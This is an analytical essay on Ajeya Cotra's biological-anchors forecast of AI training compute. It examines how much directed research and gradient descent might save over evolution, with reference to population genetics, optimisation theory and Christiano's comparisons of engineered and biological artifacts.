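Cotra took long horizons seriously because she doubted that researchers could soon write a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft, trained for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while professional human players train for a few. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, had not become dramatically better at learning from limited experience in decades. In her view, training would therefore have to discover an efficient learning algorithm, as evolution did. Evolution selected for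 fast learning over generations that lasted months or years, and she took that length of time as the default needed to tell which of two similar models learns better.

The long-horizon hypothesis thus assumes feedback as slow as evolution's but still requires 3 OOM less compute, because it searches by gradient descent. The further reductions in the short- and medium-horizon hypotheses depend on people finding quicker feedback. For example, a human supervisor can reward an action that is likely to work out well, as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth long before she sees any benefit. Developers can also train a model to imitate experts, or split a long problem into short steps. Some long-term skills may need few examples anyway. OpenAI's system for the game Dota had a training horizon of only about two minutes but beat strong human players in matches of about 20 minutes, largely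 because it was so good at fast combat.

Here research effort directly replaces evolutionary search, because a person judges what will work instead of waiting to see which animals reproduce. Moving from the long to the medium horizon saves about 3.5 orders of magnitude of compute, and moving from the medium to the short saves about as much again.

How far developers can shorten the horizon is hard to estimate. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills that take one second, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. The compute requirement is proportional to the horizon, so the guess for q changes the implied gain by about 5 OOM. Cotra began her investigation expecting long-horizon training to account for most of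 the compute and ended it very uncertain.

The forecast also includes a disadvantage relative to evolution. Cotra gave the model ten times the brain's computation per second, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A larger model also needs more training data, so making it ten times larger raises the training requirement about a hundredfold. The gains in the table already account for this increase. Cotra therefore assumes that researchers search far more efficiently than evolution did but end up with a somewhat worse design.

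The penalty is larger for the lifetime anchor. Cotra raised it by 3 OOM, from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP, which implies a 14 OOM gain over evolution. She did this because GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that developers would have to supply. She calls the choice of 3 OOM somewhat arbitrary.

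The remaining step, from 1e27 to 1e28, comes from an argument about markets. If a training run that companies could already afford were enough, one of them would probably have done it. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP, about what AlphaStar used, and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27. This is equivalent to ruling out gains above 18 OOM and discounting those between 14 and 18. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon network's, but hardly affected the others.

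### An evolution anchor centered on no gain

The 0 OOM figure for the evolution anchor is the median of a wide distribution, with a standard deviation of 5 OOM and a skew toward lower values. Cotra multiplied this by her distribution for the computation evolution used, which already included her uncertainty about dates, populations, nematodes, and how AI architectures compare with brains. Under this hypothesis, a requirement of 1e36 FLOP would not be very surprising, and the probability falls off slowly below that. For the lifetime anchor, she used the same spread but skewed it toward higher values, because that anchor is more likely to be too low.

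Cotra chose a median of 0 OOM even though she thinks there are fairly easy ways to improve on evolution. She hoped the improvements would offset the computation she had left out. She also wanted to preserve the order of the hypotheses. The evolution anchor is meant to describe a world where the available methods search less efficiently than gradient descent, but if she had lowered it by several OOM, it would have required less compute than the long-horizon network, which does use gradient descent. Finally, she wanted to leave room for the view, which she expected some machine-learning researchers to hold, that even evolution's total computation would fall well short.

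Neither reason is evidence about how much research can save. They reasonably keep the hypothesis distinct from its neighbors, but this means the median of 0 OOM isn't Cotra's estimate of the gain. She expresses her view through the low weight, 10%, that she gives the hypothesis. Anyone who thinks engineers will easily beat natural selection should lower that weight rather than move the anchor and keep the weight the same.

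She is about 90% confident that the amount of compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, and about 80% confident that the amount in the long-horizon network anchor, or less, would be. She can see how someone might put the second figure as low as a third. Her best evidence is that AI systems had already used a tiny fraction of evolution's computation to make substantial progress on recognizing objects and controlling movement, abilities that natural selection strongly favored.

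She also argues from how large 1e41 FLOP is. Developers could use it to train a model more than 8 OOM larger than those of 2020, on far more data than current trends suggest it would need. Few experts have considered a run that large, so she sees little reason to be confident that it would fail. This is a good reply to a confident skeptic, but it is weak support for 90%, because nobody has seen such a run succeed either. In the remaining 10% of cases, her forecast assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century.

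### Copying the genome's compression

The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far too few to list the strength of every connection in a brain. Evolution therefore searched among short recipes for growing large brains, a much smaller space than all possible large brains. Under the genome anchor, researchers do something similar by keeping the long horizon but training only about 7.5e8 parameters instead of about 3e14. This takes 4.5 OOM less compute than training the long-horizon network.

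Cotra doubts that anyone could design such an architecture in a few years. Each parameter would take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in an ordinary network. Researchers would need to understand how genes build a brain, or invent an equally good encoding without that understanding. Gradient descent might also fail to search the resulting space. She would expect people to be using a network like this already if it were easy to design, since it would take much less compute to train.

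She finds it more plausible to use the genome as a hint about how much of a model's training needs long horizons, but she describes a test that counts against this too. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If genome size determined the cost, a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person might have cost only a few million dollars to train in 2020, compared with about $200 million for an ordinary network. Researchers had tried to build models that learn quickly, and none had come close. That result is more informative than most of the evidence about the anchors because researchers could already afford the cheaper experiment.

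### Does the forecast count research twice?

Research effort enters the forecast first through the two to five years of design work, and again through a yearly fall in the requirement as algorithms improve. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that efficiency doubles every two to three years, up to a cap that depends on the hypothesis. (For the lifetime anchor, the figure was slightly slower.) She gave the most expensive hypotheses the most room to improve:

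| Hypothesis | Time for the requirement to halve | Largest fall by 2100 | Gain over evolution after that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 15 OOM |
| Short-horizon neural network | 3 years | 2 OOM | 12 OOM |
| Genome anchor | 3 years | 3 OOM | 10.5 OOM |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2 years | 3 OOM | 9.5 OOM |
| Long-horizon neural network | 2 years | 4 OOM | 7 OOM |
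| Evolution anchor | 2 years | 5 OOM | 5 OOM |

Even under the evolution anchor, research eventually outperforms evolution by a factor of 100,000, although the hypothesis assumes that researchers have no net advantage as of 2020.

In principle, the design period adds nothing to the yearly fall in the compute requirement, because every project gets one, whatever year it starts. The requirement for 2030 is what a project would need if it started with the knowledge of 2030 and then did its own two to five years of design work. It is lower than the requirement for 2020 because the starting knowledge is better.

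If the forecaster assumes that transformative AI arrives as soon as the computation is affordable, the project gets the results of its design work without waiting for them. Some of those results may overlap with the discoveries that lower the requirement for everyone. At Cotra's rates for the evolution and neural-network anchors, two to five years of progress amounts to between 0.2 and 0.75 OOM. Astral Codex Ten puts actual progress at about threefold a year, which would amount to 1 to 2.4 OOM over the same period. Either amount is small compared with the 13 OOM between the top and bottom of the first table.

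The treatment of horizons could cause a larger error. Cotra thought that developers would need a lot of infrastructure and know-how to get horizons down to a few minutes, and that this was more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. If her 20% for the short-horizon network already accounts for that future work, she may be counting some of it again in the yearly fall. But if the 20% reflects only what was possible at the start, the forecast omits some future research, because the weights stay the same while the methods improve. She acknowledges that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely over time.

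The omission looks like the bigger problem. Cotra assigned the weights to the compute requirement with 2020 methods. Moving from a long horizon to a medium one reduces that requirement by about 3.5 orders of magnitude, which is more than all the further progress allowed until 2100 under most of the hypotheses. Letting the weights shift would have made the forecast's median date earlier.

### What later forecasts kept

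Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. Others kept her framework but changed its assumptions. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, would cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. In the comments on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's post announcing her report, one reader argued that everyone should build on her model instead of averaging it with others. For instance, someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the compute requirement and replace the rate at which it falls. This flexibility is useful, but users have to supply their own estimate of how efficient research is.

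According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's GATE model use Cotra's method to set the training requirement, then add the effect of AI systems doing AI research. They divide research and development into many tasks and forecast how much more effective computation it would take to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. Research progress depends on the labor and experiment compute put into it, instead of following a fixed yearly rate. Evolution affects these models only through the training requirement, where it mostly affects the high end.

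Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. Most of this 23-year change therefore came from automation and faster growth in effective computation, not from a new view of how research compares with evolution. The compute requirement still matters, but how much depends on the model's other settings. In early 2023, Davidson's model gave dates from about 2029 to 2044 for requirements between 1e30 and 1e35 FLOP. If research effort improved software twice as effectively, the range was only 2027 to 2033.

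Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* puts a bound on the requirement without relying on biology. It uses a framework by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu based on neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink as its training computation grows. Barnett's own central estimate was between 1e30 and 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he regarded 1e40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. Dividing evolution's total by the central range gives a gain of 6 to 11 OOM, close to the middle of Cotra's table. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two methods aren't fully independent, since Cotra also used scaling laws for her neural networks and her genome anchor.

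The AI Futures team, which made the 2025 model, has also used a threshold based on task length instead of FLOP. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's guess that AI systems will begin to speed up their own development substantially once they can handle tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. A forecaster can extrapolate the length of tasks that AI systems complete without estimating how much computation evolution used.

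Astral Codex Ten uses the same kind of measurement to argue that Cotra's shortest horizon is ruled out, since AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and the world hasn't been transformed. But this argument treats the length of a task as if it were the length of the feedback loop in training. A model trained on short steps may learn to do long tasks, a possibility Cotra listed. The short-horizon hypothesis is about what happens at around 1e31 FLOP with 2020 methods, and developers probably haven't reached the equivalent yet.

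Developers have probably passed the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, applied to GPT-3's 1e23 FLOP in 2020, makes the largest training runs of late 2026 equivalent to about 1.5e29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 15 times the median, and the world economy is not doubling every 2.5 years. This doesn't refute the anchor, because the anchor has a long tail of higher requirements and progress measured on today's tasks may overstate progress toward a transformative model. But it does make a gain over evolution of more than about 12 OOM with 2020 methods hard to defend. At the same growth rate, developers will reach the short-horizon median in about 2028, which will test a gain of 10 OOM.

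## Why might directed search be cheaper than natural selection?

Cotra's six hypotheses imply gains over evolution of 0 to 13 orders of magnitude. People usually expect a gain because natural selection is blind, while AI developers direct their search. This argument combines two substitutions. Gradient descent replaces selection in setting a network's parameters, and researchers' reasoning replaces selection in choosing designs, such as the architecture and the learning algorithm. Natural selection did both jobs by changing the genome, which specifies some of the brain's connections and the rules by which it learns.

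The theory is much better for gradient descent than for reasoning. Gradient descent is a procedure that runs on a computer, so mathematicians can compare how much computation it and blind search need to solve the same problem. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a researcher's reasoning, so the arguments about design rely on toy models built on assumptions about what a designer knows.

### How slowly a good mutation spreads

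In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used two formulas from population genetics to argue that selection is very inefficient. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers 3% more offspring on average (s = 0.03). It starts in a single animal, which may well die young for unrelated reasons. The chance that the mutation eventually spreads to the whole population is about 2s, or 6%, whatever the population's size. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(N) / s generations, where N is the number of animals, which is 768 generations for N = 100,000. Few mutations help this much, and one with a 1% advantage would need 2,763 generations to spread through a population of a million.

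The right mutation may take much longer to occur. A copying error changes any given base of DNA about once in 100 million copies, so a particular mutation arises about once every 1,000 generations among 100,000 animals. Since 94% of these mutations die out, the average wait for one that lasts is about 17,000 generations.

Mutations that depend on each other spread even more slowly. In Yudkowsky's example, mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that already have mutation A. When 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common, and a complex adaptation needs many such steps in a row. A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and post it online for others to copy.

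Copying a useful mutation directly into every animal could, on its own, save many lives. Selection takes about 77 million lives to spread the 3% mutation through 100,000 animals over 768 generations. If chance makes the number of offspring vary by about 100%, as in the earlier example of noisy selection, an experimenter could detect the advantage by comparing roughly 1,100 animals that have the mutation with 1,100 that don't. Running that test and then giving the mutation to every animal would use about 35,000 times fewer lives, a saving of 4.5 OOM. But this overstates the saving, because selection also tests many other mutations in the same 77 million lives. The true saving depends on how many mutations selection can act on at once.

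### How much information selection can gain

Biologists have tried to measure how much information natural selection adds to a genome. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) defined this information by how unlikely the genome would be to arise by chance, with each additional bit halving the probability. Kimura showed that the rate of gain is proportional to the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. His estimate of that loss gives a rate of about 0.29 bits per generation and a total of about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago.

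R. P. Worden reached a similar limit in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995). Intuitively, selection can only choose among the offspring that exist. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has picked one child in eight, which is 3 bits of information. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* notes that Worden's limit applies to the whole species, not to each couple. If so, a larger population doesn't gain information any faster, and nearly all of the computation by 1e21 worms was redundant.

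The physicist David MacKay found a much higher limit for animals that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has G bits, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good bits. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about one bit per generation, but it can gain on the order of √G bits if parents also shuffle their genomes together. When about half the bits are good, the number of good bits varies by about √G / 2 from one animal to the next. Removing the worse half of the animals therefore raises the average by about 0.4√G, and shuffling restores the variation for the next round. For G = 1e8, √G is 10,000 bits per generation, more than 30,000 times Kimura's rate.

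MacKay's model assumes that each bit contributes to fitness independently of the others. Real genes interact, so √G is probably far too optimistic for most organisms. The lower limit is also doubtful. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky combined a limit of one bit per generation with the rate of copying errors and concluded that the meaningful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes. The simulation he then wrote to check this didn't give the expected result, and another programmer's version suggested that a genome could hold vastly more. Yudkowsky added a note advising readers not to cite his calculation.

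Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain much of the disagreement. They define information as how much selection changes which outcomes are likely. They prove that a population of N animals gains at most kNC bits per generation, where C measures, in bits, how unequally the animals reproduce because of their genes, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

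This limit is N times higher than Kimura's and Worden's, because Kimura and Worden ignored chance. Selection gains only one bit per unit of C when it is strong enough to make the better gene certain to spread, but it can gain up to N bits per unit when it is weak and only shifts the odds. In one simulation of 40 animals with 1,000 genes under weak selection, the better version of each gene was present about two-thirds of the time instead of half. That is less than a tenth of a bit per gene, but the thousand genes together held 88 bits at a C of only 0.0012.

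For a population of 10,000 with C = 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection is strong and some reverses when conditions change. Still, selection may be much less wasteful than it would be if mutations spread one at a time.

None of these limits gives a usable estimate of G, the efficiency gain over evolution (not MacKay's G, which is genome size). Computation per bit of information can't be the right measure either, because evolution produced millions of other species with the same computation, and a bit that helps specify a learning algorithm matters far more than one that helps store the name of a town. The human genome holds at most 6e9 bits, so Cotra's 1e41 FLOP comes to at least 1.7e31 FLOP per bit. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1e23 FLOP (the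 earlier figure of 1e23 is rounded to a power of ten) for 175 billion parameters, or 1.8e12 FLOP per parameter. If each parameter holds one bit, AI training already beats evolution on this measure by almost 19 orders of magnitude, which is more than the whole distance between the evolution and lifetime anchors.

### One slope for every parameter

The argument for gradient descent is easier to state precisely. Suppose we want to reduce the error of a network with n parameters. Blind variation changes some parameters at random, runs the network again and keeps the change if the error falls. Each run yields only the new error, a single number that doesn't show how much each parameter contributed.

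A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, each giving the rate at which the error changes as that parameter changes. To calculate them, the computer runs the network forward and stores the intermediate results. It then works backward from the error, one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus. Many parameters affect the error through the same later layers, so the computer can calculate the effect of those layers once and reuse it. According to Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, calculating all the slopes of a function takes at most about four times as much computation as calculating the function once, however many parameters there are. For a network with a billion parameters, that is equivalent to about four runs, whereas measuring the slopes by changing one parameter at a time would take a billion and one runs.

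Blind search doesn't need to measure every slope, but it makes less progress per step. With many parameters, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction of steepest improvement. For a smooth function with n parameters, the improvement we can guarantee from a step in a random direction averages only 1/n of what we can guarantee from a gradient step.

Nesterov worked out what this means for a whole search. His method makes a small random change, measures how much the function rises or falls, then moves along the same line by an amount proportional to the result, reversing direction if the change made things worse. For convex functions, which have no false valleys, he proved that the method usually needs at most about n times as many steps as a standard gradient method, where n is the number of variables. He later published the result with Vladimir Spokoiny as *Random Gradient-Free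 Minimization of Convex Functions*. In the 2011 version, the factor can rise to n² for functions with sharp corners if the method has to estimate slopes by comparing nearby values.

If each random step takes two runs and each gradient step takes four, gradient descent reduces computation by a factor of at most about n / 2 for smooth functions of n parameters. That is 11 orders of magnitude for GPT-3 and 14 for Cotra's brain-scale networks, which have 3e14 parameters. These figures are upper bounds on how far random search falls behind the guarantee for gradient descent, so they don't establish that it falls that far behind in practice. Neural networks also aren't convex, and for non-convex functions Nesterov's results cover only how quickly a method reaches a point where the slopes are nearly zero, which may not be a good solution. But natural selection is cruder than Nesterov's random search,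 because when a harmful mutation disappears, the opposite change doesn't become any more likely.

#### When the gap shrinks

The penalty for blind search depends on how many directions matter, which can be far fewer than the number of parameters. Suppose the error depends on only r of a network's n parameters. Random changes to the others have no effect, so Nesterov's method improves the r that matter as if the others didn't exist, and the penalty is about r instead of n. If r is 1,000 in a network with a billion parameters, gradient descent saves about 3 orders of magnitude instead of 9. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained network to a new task, seems close to this case, since adjusting a small number of directions is often enough.

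The gap also shrinks when the computer can't calculate the slopes. If a robot drops a cup, the backward pass can go through the network that controlled its arm but not through the cup or the floor. Reinforcement learning then has to estimate the slopes from the results of many trials, which brings back much of the noise of blind search. This is a serious limitation for long-horizon training, where the result may arrive a year after the action that caused it.

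#### What evolution was setting

A penalty of 14 orders of magnitude would also be wrong for evolution, because selection searched over genomes, not individual connections. The relevant n is at most 3 billion, the number of bases in the human genome. It may be less than 450 million, since Hledík and colleagues cite evidence that less than 15% of the genome is under detectable selection. By Nesterov's formula, gradient descent could then save at most 8 or 9 orders of magnitude.

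Cotra's genome anchor, which trains a genome-sized set of parameters, implies a gain of 7.5 orders of magnitude. That is most of the theoretical maximum, and achieving it would require gradients that nobody knows how to calculate, because a genome is a sequence of discrete letters and affects behavior only after an animal has grown.

Gradient descent on an ordinary network avoids this difficulty by training the connections directly. But an animal's brain does mostly the same thing during its lifetime, so evolved brains already had part of gradient descent's advantage over selection. Comparing gradient descent with random mutation doesn't help to establish whether it is better or worse than the brain's own learning rule.

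### Choosing designs by reasoning

Gradient descent needs something it can adjust by small amounts, and many decisions about a learner, such as which kind of architecture to use or what to reward, can't be adjusted that way. Yudkowsky lists several things people can do in such cases that selection can't: design a part because they plan to add another later, change several parts together, learn from a single test, concentrate on whatever is going wrong, and decide which changes are worth trying.

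The fair comparison is between reasoning and cumulative selection, which builds on what already works. As Moravec noted, natural selection doesn't try every combination, so comparing reasoning with exhaustive search would exaggerate the advantage of reasoning. For example, thirty yes-or-no decisions allow about a billion designs, but a researcher who knows that the decisions don't interact can settle them with thirty tests.

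#### Chaitin's three searches

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin compared all three kinds of search using a toy model in *Proving Darwin* (2012). Each organism is a computer program that outputs a single whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. The target is the largest number that any program of N bits can produce. A mutation is a random program that rewrites the organism, and shorter mutations are more likely. The new organism replaces the old one if its number is larger.

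| Search | Mutations tried, roughly | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 2^N | 1e30 |
| Cumulative evolution | Between N² and N³ | 1e4 to 1e6 |
| Directed, with the best mutation every time | N | 100 |

Evolution avoids nearly all the waste of exhaustive search. The perfect designer is still more efficient by a factor of between N and N², so its advantage grows with the size of the problem. This advantage is only 2 to 4 orders of magnitude for N = 100, but it would be 6 to 12 for N = 1 million.

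Chaitin's result is a proof about an idealized world. The model has to discard programs that would run forever, which no computer can reliably identify, so Chaitin assumes an oracle that does it. He counts mutations and ignores the computation needed to test them. The model favors evolution by allowing mutations that sensibly rewrite a whole organism, which copying errors in DNA rarely do. It favors designers even more, because its directed search always chooses the best possible mutation. Human researchers are somewhere between the last two rows of the table, but the model doesn't determine where.

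#### Valiant's restricted learner

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treated evolution as a kind of machine learning. In his model, an organism is a rule for responding to conditions, and an ideal rule gives the best response in every case. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants. Selection compares their average performance over a limited number of experiences and picks one that does better than its parent or, if none does, one that does about as well. Valiant calls a class of ideal rules evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal within a number of generations that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, n (as a fixed power, such as n³).

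He proved that anything evolvable in this sense is also learnable from examples, but that some learnable functions, such as parity, are not evolvable. Suppose there are 100 conditions that can be on or off, and the best response depends on whether an odd number of some hidden subset are on. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, every wrong guess at the subset gives the right response exactly half the time. A guess that is wrong about one condition does no better than a guess that is wrong about fifty, so selection can't favor guesses that are closer to correct, and there are about 1e30 subsets to try. A learner that can examine individual cases can treat each one as an equation and solve for the subset after slightly more than 100 cases.

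Reasoning has a proven, exponential advantage over selection here, but gradient descent does not. When gradient descent averages its slopes over many examples, it also fails on parity, because the averages contain almost no information about which conditions matter. Reasoning succeeds by working out what the individual examples imply, which is closer to what a researcher does with experimental results.

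I think Valiant's exponential gap between learning and selection should affect a forecast very little. It concerns problems that selection can't solve in a reasonable time, and intelligence probably isn't one of them, since evolution did produce it. For problems that both methods can solve, his theory allows any polynomial difference. If a learner takes n⁴ steps on a problem of size 1,000, selection needs 3 orders of magnitude more steps if it takes n⁵, and 12 orders of magnitude more if it takes n⁸.

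#### Designs that selection can't reach

Foresight should help most when several parts have to change at once. The Wolfram Institute's *Foundations of Biological Evolution* explores this with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change color according to a fixed rule. The rule acts as the genome and the resulting pattern as the organism. In one version, the rule has 31 entries. Each mutation flips one entry and is kept only if the new pattern is at least as fit as the old one, measured, for example, by how long it lasts before dying out.

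Evolution often gets stuck. Of 2,407 patterns, 984 are dead ends from which no improvement is possible, and only about 0.007% of the possible paths lead to one of the longest-lasting patterns. When the goal is a pattern with sides in a ratio of exactly 3 to 1, a suitable rule exists, but no sequence of acceptable single changes reaches it. Evolution also can't start from the empty rule, because flipping any one entry produces either the same pattern or one that grows forever, which has no fitness. The search therefore has to begin with two entries already switched on.

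A designer who understood the rules could flip both entries together, but blind search could also find the right pair in fairly few tries, since 31 entries form only 465 pairs. If ten entries had to change together, there would be 44 million combinations. The value of foresight therefore depends on how many parts must change at once without any useful step in between. Nobody knows this number for the brain, though it can't have been very large at any stage if evolution produced the brain without extraordinary luck.

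### What selection has in its favor

Natural selection can test a very large number of variants at once. In a single interbreeding population of ten billion animals, the 3% mutation would arise about 100 times in every generation, and about six of those copies would go on to spread. The wait of 17,000 generations would disappear, while the time to spread would only double, to about 1,535 generations. Evolution would be much faster, but this doesn't help in a compute forecast, because simulating ten billion animals takes 100,000 times as much computation per generation as simulating 100,000.

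Natural selection also doesn't need anyone to define success, because it acts directly on whether animals survive and reproduce, though a rerun of evolution would have to simulate both. Gradient descent reduces whatever error its designers specify, and researchers choose among designs using benchmarks and small experiments, which can mislead them about what will work at full scale.

Recombination lets useful mutations from different animals combine in one descendant, as in MacKay's model. It can also break up combinations of genes that are useful only together, so its value depends on how strongly genes interact.

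Finally, evolution can improve the variation it works with. For example, if a gene is accidentally duplicated, one copy can keep its original function while the other changes, which is how large families of related receptors arose. Similarly, if the environment keeps switching between two states that favor different pairs of traits, a lineage in which one mutation changes both traits will adapt faster after each switch than a lineage that needs several. It is less clear that selection favors such flexibility for its own sake, since a mutation usually spreads because it helps its bearer now. But flexibility that arises as a side effect still makes later mutations more useful than purely random changes would be.

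Large genomes may also speed up evolution. The Wolfram Institute's *Towards a Theory for the Speed of Biological Evolution* finds that evolution in a simple model gets faster as the genome gains dimensions. Each added gene gives a genome another neighbor one mutation away, which helps when any one of many fit genomes will do. This is consistent with Nesterov's result that more parameters slow blind search down, because that result applies when a search has to adjust all the parameters toward a particular optimum. Finding a workable brain design may be more like searching for any one of many fit genomes, in which case n / 2 greatly overstates gradient descent's advantage.

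Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised the more practical objection that blind variation can be worth using if each trial takes few resources, especially on systems that engineers don't understand well enough to improve by reasoning. Yudkowsky replied that genetic algorithms do well on short programs with clear criteria for success but fail on anything much larger, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with size. Both points seem right to me. They imply that the advantage of reasoning depends on how much researchers know, and that when researchers can't predict which ideas will work, their search isn't very different from selection.

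### From direction to size

The gain from better design choices is q / p, where p is the chance that a random change improves a design and q is the chance that a researcher's proposed change does. If one random change in a million helps and one proposal in ten does, researchers need 100,000 times fewer tests, a gain of five orders of magnitude. If one random change in a hundred helps, because the design is easy to modify, the same researchers gain only a factor of ten. The gain would be smaller still if researchers' tests took more compute or their improvements were smaller.

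There is good theoretical reason to expect q to be larger than p, since people who know anything relevant should do better than chance, and to expect gradient descent to beat random changes wherever the computer can calculate slopes. Theory therefore supports quite strongly that directed search brings some gain, but it doesn't give values for p or q. The size of the gain depends on how many directions matter, how many parts must change together and how well researchers predict results. Plausible estimates range from almost no gain to more than ten orders of magnitude.

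The separate savings also overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total. For instance, part of the 4.5 OOM saved by testing a mutation and copying it to every animal comes from avoiding blind trials, which gradient descent would avoid anyway. A forecaster has to estimate G from cases where human effort can be compared with evolution, or with evolutionary algorithms, on the same problem.

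## Have engineers matched what evolution designed?

Engineers and natural selection have both found ways to pump blood, detect light, store energy and fly. If engineers' solutions tend to be worse than evolution's by a similar factor across these tasks, that factor might also apply to AI. Cotra used a brief comparison of this kind by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on her report. Christiano concluded that human artifacts typically need 2 to 3 orders of magnitude (OOM) more energy or mass than their biological counterparts for the same performance, and that manufacturing them adds a further 2 to 4 OOM to the cost. The gaps were smaller than he had first estimated, and surprisingly consistent.

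### Solar panels, kidneys and computer chips

For operation, Christiano mostly compared the energy that the artifact and its biological counterpart use to do the same job. For manufacturing, he converted the artifact's price into energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour and compared this with the food energy in the living tissue.

| Artifact | Natural counterpart | Measure | Artifact's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
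| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy cost | 3 OOM worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy cost | 1 to 2 OOM worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Conversion of sunlight | 1 OOM better |
| Solar panel | Fast-growing water plant | Time to repay the energy used to make it | 4 OOM worse |
| Plant that turns electricity into liquid fuel | Liver | Time to repay the energy used to make it | 2 OOM worse |
| V100, an Nvidia chip for AI | Brain | FLOP per joule | 1 to 2 OOM worse |
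| V100 | Brain | Energy to manufacture | 4 OOM worse |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Overall performance for its power | 3 to 4 OOM worse |
| Machine locomotion | Animal locomotion | Energy cost | 2 OOM worse |

Solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do but take much longer to produce as much energy as was used to make them. A large solar installation cost about $1 per watt, and $1 buys 20 kilowatt-hours at Christiano's rate. Each watt of capacity therefore has to run for 20,000 hours to generate the energy its price would buy, which takes about 4,000 days at five hours of strong sun a day. The fastest-growing water plants double in half a day, so the panel takes about 8,000 times as long. But the price of a panel covers much more than energy, and Christiano thought this could exaggerate evolution's advantage by up to a factor of ten. If the price of panels halved, so would the estimated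 gap, even with the same technology.

Christiano's estimate of the energy needed to manufacture a panel is less reliable. He compared 10 square meters of panel, which take about 40,000 kilowatt-hours to make by his conversion, with 10 square meters of leaf containing 0.01 kilowatt-hours, and described the gap as about 6 orders of magnitude. This assumes that the leaves weigh 40 grams in total, although he had earlier given the weight of rice leaves as 20 to 50 grams per square meter. That range is also typical of dry leaves, which contain about 4 kilocalories per gram, not the 0.2 he took from fresh spinach, which is mostly water. Correcting both errors gives 1 to 2 kilowatt-hours and a gap of 4 to 5 orders of magnitude. Christiano could tell that something was wrong, because his numbers implied that a leaf captures as much energy as it took to grow in about a minute, more than 100 times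 faster than any plant grows. With the corrections, this takes a few hours of sunshine, which fits the growth of real plants.

The dialysis entry has a similar problem. A dialysis machine uses about 170 watts, averaged over a week. Christiano guessed that kidneys use 0.5 watts because they make up about 0.5% of the body's weight. But kidneys are unusually active and use around 7% of a resting body's energy, or about 6 watts. The machine therefore uses about 30 times as much power as kidneys, rather than the several hundred times implied by Christiano's guess.

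The comparison between the chip and the brain depends on how many FLOP/s the brain performs, which nobody knows. Christiano assumed 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts for the brain, compared with 5e13 on 300 watts for the V100. That makes the brain 300 times more efficient, a figure he reduced by about a factor of ten, partly because the brain probably needs less numerical precision. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay reviewing Cotra's report, gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain. Without that reduction, the brain would be 3 times more efficient than the chip at the low end and 30,000 times at the high end.

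Christiano's choice of examples may also make engineers look better than they are. He points out that an artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the real one would often be useless, so nobody builds it and it can't appear in the table. Living things have to grow from food, work at body temperature, repair themselves and reproduce, while a solar panel only has to produce electricity.

Even with better numbers, it isn't clear why the gap should be about the same in different fields. In the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one defender of Cotra's approach admits that this claim conflicts with the intuition that each technology has its own mechanics. The commenter suggests that if engineers and evolution are both far from the best possible design, how well each does may depend mainly on how much it has searched, whatever the problem.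 Repeating the comparison with the artifacts of 1950 or 2000 would test whether the gap was also similar across fields then. Until someone does this, Christiano's table is reasonable evidence that engineered products are often somewhat worse than evolved ones, but poor evidence for any particular factor.

### Butterflies and jumbo jets

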